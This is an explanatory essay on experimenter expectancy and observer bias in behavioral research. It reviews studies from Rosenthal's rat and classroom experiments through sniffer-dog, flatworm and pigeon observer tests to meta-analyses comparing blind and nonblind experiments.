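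John Adair and J. S. Epstein then replaced the students with tape recordings. They recorded students who expected high or low ratings reading the instructions, and played the tapes to new volunteers. According to Rosnow and Rosenthal, the tapes conveyed the expectations as effectively as the students had in person. With no student there to misrecord answers in the expected direction, the tone of voice must have changed the volunteers' judgments. This is good evidence that expectations can change what people do. It is weaker evidence about rats, which cannot follow instructions but can feel how they are handled.

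Rosenthal and Jacobson tested whether teachers' expectations affect pupils at an elementary school in South San Francisco. In 1964 they gave teachers the names of about 20 percent of the pupils, chosen at random, and told them that test results showed these children were due for an intellectual spurt. By the end of the school year the named children had gained more IQ points than the others, mostly in first and second grade. An IQ test leaves less room for biased scoring than a teacher's impression does, but a teacher who gives the test can still encourage some children more than others. Stephen Raudenbush and A. S. Bryk later analyzed 18 randomized replications and found the effect less likely when teachers already knew the pupils.

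### The failed replications

Other researchers soon reported that they could not find the effect. Ingraham and Harrington (1966) examined whether experimenters' experience reduced the bias in work with rats, and found no statistically significant differences between their groups. A published response included a reanalysis of their data and a somewhat different interpretation.

Theodore Barber and colleagues tried five times to reproduce the effect with the photo-rating task, and failed. Jacob (1968) also failed to reproduce it in *The experimenter bias effect*, which added a group of experimenters with no expectation. The volunteers' guesses about what the experimenter expected differed between the groups, but their ratings did not shift to match, so people can evidently notice an expectation without acting on it.

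Rosenthal's answer was that a nonsignificant result is not the same as no effect. Significance also depends on the number of subjects, and the relevant number here is often tiny. Rosenthal and Fode gave the labels to students, not to individual rats, so their maze experiment really compared six students with six. With groups of that size, a conventional test is significant only if

d × √(6/2) > 2.23, which means d > 1.29

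Such a test would usually miss even a large effect of 0.8. A failed replication of that size therefore tells us little.

The same arithmetic also counts against Rosenthal. If only differences above 1.29 reach significance, every significant difference found in a study of that size is at least that large, even when the true effect is much smaller. A literature of small studies will exaggerate the effect if journals prefer significant results.

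Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, made a different objection. He pointed out that Rosenthal and Fode's students had collected ratings under only one condition, whereas an experimenter compares at least two. If a student's expectation raises all the ratings by the same amount, the difference between conditions stays the same.

Chow therefore had twenty students show smiling and sad faces to 146 volunteers. He told seven students that earlier researchers had found an average rating of +5, six that they had found 0, and seven that they had found −5. Smiling faces averaged 3.32 and sad ones −0.53. The gap between them was 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 in the three groups, but these differences were not significant. The expectations did not shift the ratings as a whole either.

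Chow's result is evidence that an expected average has little effect when the faces are easy to read and one student addresses a whole group from a script. But he varied only the expected average. The expectation that threatens most research is that two groups will differ, and all of his students could see that smiling faces ought to score higher. The maze experiment is a better model of the problem, because its labels correspond to the two sides of a comparison that a real study might make.

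### The first 345 studies

Rosenthal and Donald Rubin reviewed the 345 experiments that existed by the late 1970s on how one person's expectations affect the behavior of another person or an animal. If there were no effect, about 5 percent of the studies should have reached significance by chance. The proportion was far higher in all eight research areas they covered.

| Research area | Significant in the expected direction | Average effect size (d) |
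|---|---|---|
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |
| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Judging people | 27% | 0.55 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Judging physical stimuli | 43% | 1.05 |
| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |
| Median | 39% | 0.70 |

Animal learning tops the list, which is surprising if expectations are conveyed mainly through tone of voice and facial expression. It may rank so high partly because the person who trains a rat controls almost everything that happens to it. The statistical exaggeration in small studies described above may also contribute.

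Rosenthal and Rubin also estimated how many unpublished failures would be needed to cancel the overall result. Each study's result can be converted to a z score, which is zero on average if there is no effect. The combined score is

combined z = (sum of the z scores) / √(number of studies)

The average z in the 345 studies was about 1.22, so the sum was about 421. Dividing the sum by the square root of the number of studies gives a combined score of nearly 23, where 1.645 would be just significant. Adding studies with an average z of zero increases the number of studies without changing the sum, but it would take more than 65,000 of them to bring the score down to 1.645, and nobody believes that so many exist.

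But the calculation assumes that the missing studies show no effect on average. If researchers were especially likely to leave results that contradicted the hypothesis unreported, fewer missing studies would be enough to overturn the result. The calculation also does not account for flaws in the studies that did appear. Researchers studying expectancy had expectations too, and most presumably expected to find an effect.

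Rosnow and Rosenthal also report a median d of 0.38 for doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to go unreported when the results are unremarkable, and 0.82 for all the other studies. Studies with specific controls for cheating or recording errors had a median of 0.48.

The second figure helps answer Fiske's question. If expectations had changed only the data, the effect should have nearly disappeared in studies that controlled for recording errors. It did not, so some of the change was in the subjects. The drop from 0.70 to 0.48 doesn't show how much of the effect came from recording errors, because the controlled studies may also have differed in other ways. Overall, the review suggests that expectancy effects are real and moderate on average, and that the very large figure for animals is probably too high.

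### Crossing the treatment with the expectation

Researchers can measure how much an expectation contributes to a finding by varying the expectation. In an ordinary unblinded experiment, experimenters expect an effect only in the treated animals, so treatment and expectation always occur together. An expectancy control design separates them by adding a group of treated animals whose experimenters believe they are untreated and a group of untreated animals whose experimenters believe they are treated.

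J. R. Burnham used the full design with 23 experimenters, each of whom trained one rat to choose between the arms of a T-maze. He had removed part of the brain from about half the rats and given the others sham surgery, cutting through the skull but leaving the brain alone. He labeled some rats in each group correctly and some incorrectly. The table gives the results as standardized scores, with higher scores for better learning.

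| | Labeled "lesioned" | Labeled "unlesioned" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain lesion | 46.5 | 49.0 | 47.75 |
| Sham surgery | 48.2 | 58.3 | 53.25 |
| Average | 47.35 | 53.65 | |

An unblinded study would have included only the correctly labeled rats and found a difference of 11.8 points (58.3 − 46.5). The researcher would have attributed all of it to the brain damage. In Burnham's complete table, the surgery accounts for 5.5 of those points (53.25 − 47.75) and the label for the other 6.3 (53.65 − 47.35). Slightly more than half of the apparent effect of removing brain tissue therefore came from what the experimenters had been led to believe.

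Rosnow and Rosenthal give effect sizes of 1.02 for the expectation and 0.79 for the lesion. With 23 rats, each has a margin of error of roughly ±0.9, so Burnham's experiment can't establish which effect was larger.

The label made a much larger difference for healthy rats (10.1 points) than for lesioned ones (2.5). That may be chance, but it matters to anyone who wants to save money by adding only one of the mislabeled groups. Burnham would have estimated the label's effect at 10.1 or 2.5 points, depending on which group was added.

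The design measures how much an expectation adds to the scores, but it does not show how. If Burnham's experimenters scored their own rats, a label could have changed the scores without changing how the rats performed. Distinguishing biased scoring from a real change in performance still requires the second, independent record.

### Handlers who thought they knew where the scent was

Lisa Lit and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis published the best-known test with working animals in 2011. They recruited 18 handlers, each with a dog trained to find drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that the rooms they would search might contain a target scent and that a piece of red paper would mark its location. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives.

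The university's announcement, *Explosive- and drug-sniffing dog performance is affected by their handlers' beliefs* (2011), describes four rooms. One had red paper, one had hidden sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs, one had paper marking where sausages and balls were hidden, and one had neither. Each team searched every room twice, for up to five minutes at a time. Every alert was false. Intagliata's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts* gives the total as 225, or about one and a half for each of the 144 searches.

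In a passage that Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs* reproduces, Lit and her colleagues state that the total number of alerts did not differ between conditions. The location of the alerts did differ. They clustered at the red paper more than at the sausages and balls, so the handlers' belief influenced where alerts occurred more than the dogs' interest did. People often summarize the study by saying that the dogs gave more false alerts when their handlers believed that a scent was there, but handlers had reason to expect a scent in all four rooms, and no group expected nothing. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 225 alerts would have occurred anyway.

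The study also cannot show whether the dogs or their handlers made the mistakes. An observer wrote down the location that the handler indicated (UC Davis Health, 2011), but nobody separately recorded what the dog did, so the data cannot distinguish dogs responding to cues from handlers misreporting. Misreporting need not involve self-deception, since the researchers had told the handlers what the paper markers meant and the handlers may have trusted them.

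In interviews reported in *Insights from the field*, handlers said that dogs' responses can be subtle or ambiguous and require judgment calls. Both explanations can therefore apply to the same alert. For example, a dog may hesitate at the paper because its handler has stopped there, and the handler may then read that ambiguous sign as an alert.

In a later study, *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, two experimenters reviewed video of each search and recorded the dog's trained response (a sit, or standing and staring for two seconds) separately from the handler's call. When a handler never led the dog to the sample, they counted this as the handler's error, not the dog's. If Lit and her colleagues had coded their searches this way, they could have reported how many of the 225 alerts came from dogs.

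*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* describes a more direct follow-up, with 20 professional and 39 sport teams. Each team searched three areas, the third of which was empty. Half the handlers knew that there were exactly two scents and that one area had none, while the rest knew only that there were three areas. Among the sport teams, the uninformed handlers searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Teams with informed and uninformed handlers did not differ in false alerts, which were common in both groups. In the empty area, 40 percent of professional teams and 51 percent of sport teams gave at least one.

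This is compatible with Lit's result, because the handlers' belief was much weaker. Nobody told them that a scent was in a particular spot. In a questionnaire afterward, the informed handlers did not even report a lower expectation of finding a scent in the third area. Many of the dogs had missed a scent earlier, which also gave their handlers reason to keep looking. The experiment shows that a handler's knowledge can change how a team searches without changing how often it raises a false alarm.

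Video also showed that the dogs' behavior contained some information that handlers did not report. When a team missed a scent, the professional dogs had still sniffed its location for about 9.5 seconds longer than a comparable spot nearby, and the sport dogs for about 3 seconds longer.

In a second experiment, teams were about equally accurate whether or not the judge who knew the scent's location was watching. But the judge was a researcher familiar with unintentional cueing, and a less careful judge might give the teams cues.

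Lit called her study "a real career-ender" in a radio report carried by WSIU, and handlers felt that she had tricked them. Some organizations nevertheless changed how they test. KUNR (2017) described the certification tests that Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed for the Pacific Northwest Police Detection Dog Association. He randomizes the hiding places in advance, and nobody in the room, including the person running the test, knows where they are. The definition in a standard for explosives dogs, cited in NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment*, also requires that the handler and the assessor not know whether there is any scent to find.

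In *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, dogs that follow a particular person's scent did no better than chance at picking that person's trail from among others. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of scent work outdoors. They did not test the same teams with informed handlers, so the result does not establish that earlier successes came from handlers' cues. To find that out, they would need to vary the handler's knowledge independently of whether the trail was present, as Burnham did with his labels, and film the dogs.

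## Expectations that change how the same behavior is scored

Rosenthal's students trained the rats they were scoring, so a label could have changed the rats' behavior as well as the scores. Other researchers have given observers different expectations but had them only watch the animals. In the best designs, all observers watch the same film, so any systematic difference in their scores must come from the observers.

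### Flatworms and salamanders

In *Psychology of the Scientist*, Cordaro and Ison (1963) asked undergraduate volunteers to watch planarians (small flatworms) during conditioning and report how often a worm contracted its body or turned its head in 100 trials. Five volunteers expected many responses and five expected few. A third group watched one worm under each expectation.

| Observers | Contractions per 100 trials | Head turns per 100 trials |
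|---|---|---|
| Group expecting many responses | 18 | 49 |
| Group expecting few | 1 | 10 |
| Third group, worm expected to respond often | 15.4 | 30 |
| Third group, worm expected to respond rarely | 4.8 | 15.4 |

The figure of 1 contraction comes from the retelling in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*. A database copy of the original abstract gives 9 percent, which is probably 0.9 with a missing decimal point.

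Each observer in the third group was compared with themselves, so differences in personal standards can't explain the results. They still reported about twice as many head turns when they expected them. The gap was smaller than the one between the first two groups, perhaps because a person who has decided what counts as a turn for one worm partly keeps to that decision for the next.

The first two groups watched different live worms. Random assignment of the worms is very unlikely to have produced a fivefold difference in head turns, but without a film nobody could check which group's counts were more accurate. Cordaro and Ison suggested taking photographic records.

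In *Seeing What We Want to See*, Marsh and Hanlon (2007) studied aggression and foraging in red-backed salamanders. They told one group of observers to expect certain differences between males and females, and told a second group to expect the opposite. In one experiment the observers watched live salamanders, and in the other they all watched the same videotapes.

The expectations biased the observations in both experiments, but much less than in the flatworm study. They never explained more than 13 percent of the variation in a behavior, and the bias was generally less than 20 percent of the behavior's average. Male and female observers were about equally susceptible. Marsh and Hanlon found this largely reassuring, because the bias was often small compared with the differences between individual animals.

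The result is less reassuring because the highest share of variation found for any behavior, 13 percent, corresponds to a d of about 0.77 for two groups of equal size, close to what Cohen called large. A bias that observers share can also outweigh a real difference. If males really forage 10 percent more than females, a bias of 15 percent of the average in the other direction would reverse the finding, however many salamanders the researchers watched.

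### The same film under two stories

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) trained veterinary students in a scoring method, then had them score the same recordings twice, once with true information about the animals and once with false information. The researchers slightly altered the second version of each recording so that the students would not recognize it.

The students scored pigs, cattle and hens in three separate trials:

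- **Pigs.** Students recorded friendly and hostile interactions. The ratio of friendly to hostile ones was higher when they believed that breeders had selected the pigs for good social behavior.
- **Cattle.** Students scored how heavily the animals were panting. The scores were higher when they believed the air was 5 °C warmer than it was.
- **Hens.** Students rated the birds' emotional state using a fixed set of terms. They reported more positive and fewer negative emotions when they believed the hens lived on an organic farm instead of a conventional one.

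Cattle pant more in the heat, so it is reasonable to use the temperature to interpret an unclear picture of a cow. But if a coder does this in a study of whether heat makes cattle pant, the scores are partly based on the hypothesis they are meant to test.

The size of the bias in the hen trial was related to the students' own opinions about hen welfare on the two kinds of farm. This helps to rule out the explanation that students reported what a teacher had told them about the animals out of deference, which would be a demand characteristic acting on the observer. Deference alone would not explain why the students' prior opinions mattered.

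*The effect of perceived environmental background on qualitative assessments of pig behaviour* (2009) reports a more modest result. The researchers filmed fifteen pigs against a neutral background and digitally pasted each one into an indoor and an outdoor scene. They concluded that the background might slightly shift observers' descriptions of the pigs but was unlikely to distort them seriously. The effect may be smaller because a background suggests less about a pig's mood than the word "organic" suggests about a hen's.

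### Eighty-one students and one flock of pigeons

Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, wanted to compare a measurement prone to bias with one that should resist it. Their observers were third-year students in an animal behavior course at the University of Melbourne. The day before class, each student received one of two emails, chosen at random. One said that the pigeons in a video had just survived winter, which about 30 percent of pigeons do not. The other said that the pigeons lived near a railway station where people dumped 5 to 10 kilograms of bread and seed a day, so many were full by evening.

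Every student then watched the same 62-second video of about 200 pigeons on a patch of grass. They estimated the percentage of the flock that was feeding, then counted the pecks of two pigeons of their choice, one at a time, through the whole video. The estimate seemed more subjective than the counts. On the form where they entered these numbers, they also stated whether the email had led them to expect hungry or full birds.

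Expectations had no clear effect on the supposedly subjective estimate. The two email groups differed by half a percentage point, with an interval from about −9 to +8 percentage points. The average estimate was about 35 percent, so a bias a quarter that size could have gone undetected.

The peck counts did differ, but only under one way of grouping the students.

| How the researchers grouped the 81 students | Pecks per minute, "hungry" | Pecks per minute, "full" | Difference (95% interval) |
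|---|---|---|---|
| By the email they received | 10.3 | 8.6 | 1.6 (−2.0 to 5.4) |
| By the expectation they stated | 11.4 | 7.2 | 4.1 (0.9 to 8.0) |

The groupings differ because 24 students stated the opposite of what their email implied. Keaney and colleagues think these students most likely had not read the email. If students who had not read it guessed, about 24 others would have guessed right, so more than half the class may not have had the story in mind.

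They therefore treat the stated expectation as the better measure. It may well be closer to what the students believed, but using it weakens the claim that belief caused the counts. The emails were randomly assigned, so the groups that received them should otherwise be alike. The stated expectations were not assigned, so the students who stated "hungry" may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how carefully they worked.

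A bigger problem is that the students stated their expectation after watching the birds. A student who had forgotten the email and had just counted fifteen pecks would reasonably answer that the birds were hungry, so the count would have produced the expectation.

The random assignment still provides some information. The mismatches ran about equally in both directions, so the emails raised the share of students who expected hungry birds by only about 40 percentage points, from roughly 32 to 73 percent. If the emails affected the counts only by changing this expectation, dividing by that share gives the effect on a student whose expectation actually changed:

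1.6 / 0.40 ≈ 4 pecks per minute

The same division gives an interval of about −5 to +13, so the randomized comparison is compatible with both an effect of 4.1 pecks and no effect. Asking the students for their expectation before the video would have avoided this problem, and Keaney and colleagues recommend doing so in future versions.

### How a simple count went wrong

Both groups' peck counts were far too high to represent the flock. Keaney and colleagues laid a grid over a still image from the video and used random numbers to choose 35 pigeons. These averaged 1.3 pecks a minute, and 12 of them (34 percent) never pecked. Of the 162 pigeons that students chose, only 16 (10 percent) never pecked, because a student who has to count pecks naturally picks a bird that is pecking.

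Expectation probably also influenced this choice. A student who thinks the birds are starving may look for one that pecks often, while a student who thinks they are full may settle for one that pecks occasionally. Both could count accurately and still report different numbers, because their choice of bird biased the result before scoring began.

Keaney and colleagues consider this more likely than miscounting, but they could not confirm it. Students were not asked to record which pigeon they had watched, so nobody could recount the same birds. The free choice of pigeon distorted the peck rate more than the expectation did. It inflated the rate by a factor of between five and nine, while the two expectation groups differed by a factor of about 1.6.

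### One assessor, blinded and unblinded

Dukkipati, Chihi and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, made a similar comparison with slices of spinal cord, which can't respond to an observer. They studied mice with a mutation that causes a form of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether C-boutons, a type of contact point on these cells, grow or shrink as the disease develops.

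An assessor measured C-boutons by tracing their outlines on microscope images. Without knowing which mice had the mutation, the assessor found no significant difference in bouton size between mutant and healthy mice. When the same person measured the same slices knowing the groups, the mutant mice's boutons came out about 20 percent smaller (effect size 1.22, p = 0.0017). The assessor did not know that the study was about blinding, so a wish to demonstrate its importance cannot explain the result.

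The comparison involves only one assessor and mice of one age, 30 days. In the unblinded round, the slices were also mixed with others. Dukkipati and colleagues did not report directly testing whether the two rounds differed, and they described the raw measurements as "not dramatically different".

It is also unclear what the assessor expected. Two of the earlier studies had found enlarged boutons in mice of about this age, so an assessor who believed them should have erred in the other direction. The result is good evidence that knowing which group each mouse is in can affect a measurement, but weaker evidence that it moves the measurement toward a particular hypothesis.

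The choice of what to measure mattered here too, even with blinding. In slices from 90-day-old mice, mutant boutons appeared 8 percent smaller than healthy ones with about five boutons measured per cell, but 16 percent larger with about two and a half. An assessor who is free to choose which few boutons to measure can get either result while tracing each one correctly.

### What makes a measurement vulnerable

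Expectation can decide only cases that are open to doubt. If two coders watch the same behavior and disagree only about doubtful events, then

difference in counts = number of doubtful events × difference in how often the coders count them

Suppose 40 of 100 trials contain a small head movement that could be a turn. A coder who counts 75 percent of these will report 20 more turns than one who counts 25 percent. By the same arithmetic, if both groups of flatworms behaved alike and nobody invented turns, the gap of 39 turns means at least 39 of the 100 trials were doubtful.

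Coders make more errors when categories are ambiguous or events are fast. An ant, for example, may open its jaws to threaten another ant or to ask it for food. Strong expectations increase the share of errors that favor the observer's hypothesis. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* cites evidence from several psychological studies that this share was two-thirds, where unbiased errors would have split evenly. At that rate a third of the errors do not cancel out, so a coder who misrecords 6 percent of events shifts the total by about 2 percent.

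Uhlmann, Yochum and Ampe (2020), in *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, tested whether expectations affect scoring when there is less room for doubt. They showed 436 people clips of sole, a flatfish, and asked them to score the strength of four reflexes. Each clip lasted less than 30 seconds and showed one reflex. The coders had a written description of each level from "absent" to "strong". Some clips appeared twice, once with the true time the fish had spent out of the water and once with 15 or 30 minutes added.

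Coders who believed that time out of the water weakens a fish did not give lower scores to the fish with the longer times. Uhlmann and colleagues attribute this to clear criteria and a narrow task. Inexperienced coders did score one reflex, the bending of the body, higher under the false times, but they did so whether or not they expected a weaker fish. The cause may have been slight changes the researchers made to the copies.

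Clear criteria may not prevent biased scoring when the coder knows the treatment. In *Acute Submaximal Running Potentiates the Straub Tail Response to Meperidine*, one trained observer scored how far mice raised their tails after an opioid drug. The scale used fixed angles, but the observer scored the mice live, knew the treatments and kept no video. The paper discloses this and gives two reasons to trust the scores. The response rose steadily with the dose, and several results went against the hypothesis. The second reason is stronger, because an observer who knows the doses and expects larger ones to have more effect could also produce a steady rise through biased scoring.

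When observers are free to choose what to observe, their expectations can bias the data even if every event they record is perfectly clear, which makes this bias easy to miss. In the survey of applied ethologists by Tuyttens and colleagues, respondents said that as reviewers they would be more lenient toward unblinded data when the method was objective and the researcher had no expectations than when the method was subjective. The pigeon experiment is a reason for caution about such leniency, because its designers had chosen the peck count as the objective measure.

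### The objection that the observers were novices

Most of these observers were students with little practice, and Cordaro and Ison thought it unwise to generalize from naive volunteers to sophisticated investigators. Experienced observers should have fewer doubtful cases because they know what a turn or a threat looks like.

Keaney and colleagues see no justification for claiming that students are more prone to bias than researchers. They argue that students gain nothing if the pigeons turn out to be hungry, while researchers can gain publications and funding from a significant result. They conclude that their estimate is, if anything, conservative. But researchers' incentives increase bias while their skill reduces it, and an experiment with students cannot show which effect is larger. Training does not eliminate bias, as trained physicists reported seeing Blondlot's N rays, which do not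 exist.

The fish study has some direct evidence on experienced coders, because 21 of its coders had previously scored the reflexes of at least 100 animals. Those who expected air to weaken the fish scored all four reflexes 2 to 6 points lower on a 100-point scale under the false times, but none of these differences was significant. Experienced coders who did not expect a weaker fish also scored three of the four reflexes lower, by 2 to 8 points, so expectation is an unlikely cause. Twenty-one people are too few to rule out a small bias, and the novices had shown no bias on this task either.

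## How much larger effects are in studies without blinding

The experiments on flatworms, pigs and pigeons show that expectations can bias scoring, but they don't show how much expectations inflate published results, because the observers were mostly students and the researchers chose what to tell them to expect.

To estimate how much a lack of blinding inflates effects, reviewers collect published experiments on one question, sort them by whether the paper reports blinding, and compare the average effect sizes. If researchers' expectations push results toward the hypothesis, the experiments without blinding should show larger effects. The averages usually come from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

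A published effect size reflects any bias from handling, scoring and selection, as well as any other differences between researchers who use blinding and those who don't.

### Fights between ants from the same nest

Ants usually tolerate members of their own colony and attack strangers of the same species. Researchers test this by putting ants together and scoring how aggressive they are, using pairs from the same nest as the control. They expect nestmates not to fight. Signs of aggression can be very brief, such as a flare of the jaws, a recoil or a bite to the leg.

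*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, by Ellen van Wilgenburg and Mark Elgar, covers 79 such experiments with nestmate controls. The papers for 23 of them (29 percent) stated that the observers did not know which colonies the ants came from. Some papers did not give enough detail to be included in both comparisons below. The effect size d measures how much more aggressive the ants were toward strangers than toward nestmates.

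| | Paper reports blinding | Paper does not report blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Observers reported aggression between nestmates | 11 of 15 experiments (73%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |
| Average d (95% interval) | 1.38 (0.46 to 2.29), 15 experiments | 2.76 (1.92 to 3.83), 18 experiments |

Observers who knew which colony each animal came from reported fewer fights than blinded observers did between nestmates, the pairs they expected not to fight. Most had little at stake in that result, because the nestmate pairs were usually only a control for a broader question.

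The average d without blinding was twice as large, but this doesn't mean that observers missed half of the aggression, because d is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose ants average 2 points on an aggression scale against strangers, with a standard deviation of 1, and an observer who isn't blinded gives nestmates zero every time. The combined spread of the two groups is √((1² + 0²)/2), or 0.71, and d is 2/0.71, or 2.8. Now suppose a blind coder notices a few threats between nestmates, so that they average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The combined spread rises to 0.95, and d falls to 1.5/0.95, or 1.6. Overlooking a few threats can therefore nearly double d while increasing the difference between the averages by only a third.

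The size of the gap is also uncertain. The difference was significant (p = 0.018), but the two intervals overlap, and d in individual experiments ranged from −0.17 to 9.68. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar also counted several experiments from the same paper or researcher as independent. A few laboratories that always use blinding and happen to study species that show little aggression toward strangers could explain part of the difference.

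### Matched pairs from evolutionary biology

Holman and colleagues tried to make the two groups of studies more alike. They looked for a blind experiment in evolutionary biology, then for a similar experiment without blinding, and repeated this until they had 93 pairs. They dropped ten pairs because at least one paper in each pair gave too little data to calculate an effect size.

They also took precautions against their own expectations. They extracted the effect sizes blind, and they asked nine people to guess from the abstracts which study in each pair had the larger effect. The guesses had no clear relation to the real difference, so it would have been hard to use the abstracts to choose pairs that favored the hypothesis.

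The nonblind study had the larger effect in 53 of the 83 remaining pairs, compared with about half expected by chance (p = 0.015). The nonblind study's effect size was larger by 0.55 on average, and the median difference was 0.38. The median is a better guide because two studies had effect sizes of 18.0 and 9.1.

A meta-analysis that also allowed for the number of authors on each paper put the difference at 0.29, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.55. Holman and colleagues converted this into the figure that people usually quote, an inflation of 27 percent:

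inflation = (1.17 + 0.19) / (1.17 + 0.19 − 0.29) − 1 = 1.36 / 1.07 − 1 ≈ 0.27

Here 1.17 is the average effect size, 0.19 is the adjustment for the number of authors, and 0.29 is the amount by which blinding lowers the effect. The percentage is very uncertain, since replacing 0.29 with the two ends of its interval gives a range of 2 to 68 percent. Leaving out the adjustment for authors, which was not significant, gives 33 percent.

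The blind studies were also larger, with about 66 subjects on average compared with about 39 in the nonblind ones, a difference that just missed significance. Holman and colleagues say that comparing effect sizes instead of p-values reduces this problem. But, as with the maze experiment, a small study reaches significance only if its effect is large. With two equal groups, d must be above about 0.65 if there are 39 subjects in total, and above about 0.49 if there are 66. If journals prefer significant results, that preference could explain part of the 0.29 even if no observer was biased.

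### What the p-values show

Holman and colleagues also searched for signs of bias across the life sciences. They filtered 870,962 open-access papers for experiments and used a program to classify a paper as blind if it contained the word "blind", "blinded" or "blindly". If expectations inflate effects, papers without these words should contain smaller p-values.

Blind and nonblind papers did not differ detectably among the 7,644 that gave exact p-values, such as "p = 0.03". This analysis leaves out results given only as "p < 0.001", which are often the strongest.

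Holman and colleagues compared the share of p-values below 0.05 in a larger set of 12,710 papers. The share was significantly lower in blind papers, by an estimated 0.12, which would mean about 1.2 extra significant results in a typical nonblind paper with ten p-values.

That interpretation appears to be a mistake. The figure of 0.12 is a coefficient from a statistical model of proportions, which normally works in log-odds rather than shares. The model's baseline value of 1.29 cannot be a share because it is larger than 1. Converted from log-odds, the estimates are that about 78 percent of results are significant without blinding and 76 percent with it, a difference of about 0.2 significant results per paper.

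Even a real bias might look small in this kind of search, because the nonblind group includes papers that didn't need blinding, such as those with purely mechanical measurements. The search gives little reason to believe in a large effect across the life sciences, but it can't rule out a large effect in studies that depend on judgment.

### Patients and sick animals

Some clinical trials allow a much cleaner comparison because a blind coder and a nonblind coder assess the same patients, so only the scoring can differ. Holman and colleagues cite three reviews of such trials, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues published between 2012 and 2014. In these reviews, nonblind coders exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 27 percent when they recorded the time until an event, 36 percent when they recorded a yes-or-no outcome, and 68 percent when they used a rating scale.

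The reviews used different measures of benefit, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the largest exaggeration occurred with rating scales, which leave the most room for judgment.

The main evidence against a general effect comes from animal experiments on medical treatments. Hirst, Howick and colleagues (2014), in *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials*, combined systematic reviews of treatments for stroke, spinal cord disease, multiple sclerosis and other conditions. Twenty-eight of the reviews had data on blinding, covering 7,140 comparisons between treated and untreated groups and nearly 120,000 animals. Effect sizes were only 0.01 smaller in experiments with blind scoring, with an interval from 0.04 smaller to 0.03 larger.

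Hirst and colleagues then separated two kinds of outcome. For neurobehavioral scores, which rate how well an animal moves and behaves, effects were 0.06 smaller with blinding (interval 0.02 to 0.10). For infarct volume, the amount of brain tissue destroyed by a stroke, effects were 0.03 larger with blinding, which was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of outcome was significant (p = 0.014). Hirst and colleagues chose this split after collecting the data, which makes the result weaker evidence, but it matches the pattern in the clinical trials.

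The difference for neurobehavioral scores is still about a fifth of the difference in the matched pairs, and less than a twentieth of that in the ant experiments. Hirst and colleagues suggest that expectations matter less in animal experiments than in human trials because animals cannot report how they feel. This can't explain the contrast with ants, which don't report their feelings either. A more likely reason is that researchers who study ants are nearly certain that nestmates won't fight, while those who test a drug only hope that it works.

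The difference also varied widely between reviews. In a review of emergency medicine, blinded experiments had effects 0.66 smaller than unblinded ones. In a review of bone cancer, they had effects 0.21 larger on tissue and biochemical measures. One review of multiple sclerosis, which found a difference of 0.01, supplied more than half of the animals. Blinding therefore made almost no difference on average, but may have made a considerable difference in some fields.

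Hirst and colleagues also ran an analysis that ignored the direction of each difference, and the gap grew to 0.08. In their abstract, they present this as evidence that blinding reduces effect sizes. The analysis can't show that, because it counts a larger effect under blinding the same as a smaller one. They acknowledge that chance alone would produce some difference of this kind.

### Other reasons for the gap

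Keaney and colleagues call comparisons between blind and nonblind studies "indirect, associative evidence" for observer bias. Each study's researchers chose whether to use blinding, so the two groups of studies may differ in other ways that affect the results.

**Blinding that nobody reported.** Van Wilgenburg and Elgar counted an experiment as blind only if the paper said so, and some researchers may have used blinding without mentioning it. If this has nothing to do with their results, it makes the gap look smaller than it is:

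observed gap = (1 − share of "nonblind" studies that were really blind) × real gap

If a fifth of the studies classed as nonblind in the matched pairs were actually blind, the observed gap of 0.29 would correspond to a true gap of 0.36.

Unreported blinding could create a false gap only if it was more common in studies with large effects. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar calculated that seven misclassified experiments, or 12 percent, would be enough to make their result on nestmate aggression nonsignificant. They considered this error rate unrealistically high, and the result would lose significance only if nearly all seven had found no aggression. That could happen if researchers treated the nestmate pairs as a routine control, described them in one sentence, and left out both the blinding and an occasional bite.

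Holman and colleagues read 100 of the papers that their program had classified as nonblind and rarely found a description of blinding that the program had missed. This check could not detect blinding that a paper never mentioned.

Researchers who use blinding may also be more careful in other ways, such as assigning animals at random, using larger samples and defining behaviors more precisely. Hirst and colleagues found that effects were 0.07 smaller in experiments with random assignment, a larger difference than they found for blinding, and many experiments used both.

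Čulina (2026), in *Its never too late*, describes a similar pattern in her meta-analysis of divorce in birds, which tested whether pairs that breed poorly are more likely to separate. She rated each study's data quality using three questions, and the studies with better data showed a weaker link. Because her ratings covered data quality as a whole, the result shows how general rigor could produce a gap that reviewers would attribute to blinding.

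Holman and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing studies with similar methods, but the studies in a pair may still differ in how carefully they were done. The clinical trials with two coders remove it, because the blinded and unblinded scores come from the same trial.

Hirst and colleagues cite an estimate that one in six animal trials remains unpublished. If blind and nonblind studies go unpublished for the same reasons and at the same rate, this shouldn't reverse the direction of the comparison. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar thought publication bias might matter if blind studies with nonsignificant results were more likely to stay unpublished, but that would inflate the average effect in published blind studies and hide part of the gap. A more worrying possibility is that journals accept null results more readily from blind studies because they trust them more. The missing null results would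 then be mostly nonblind, and the nonblind average would be too high. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar had too few studies to test for either pattern.

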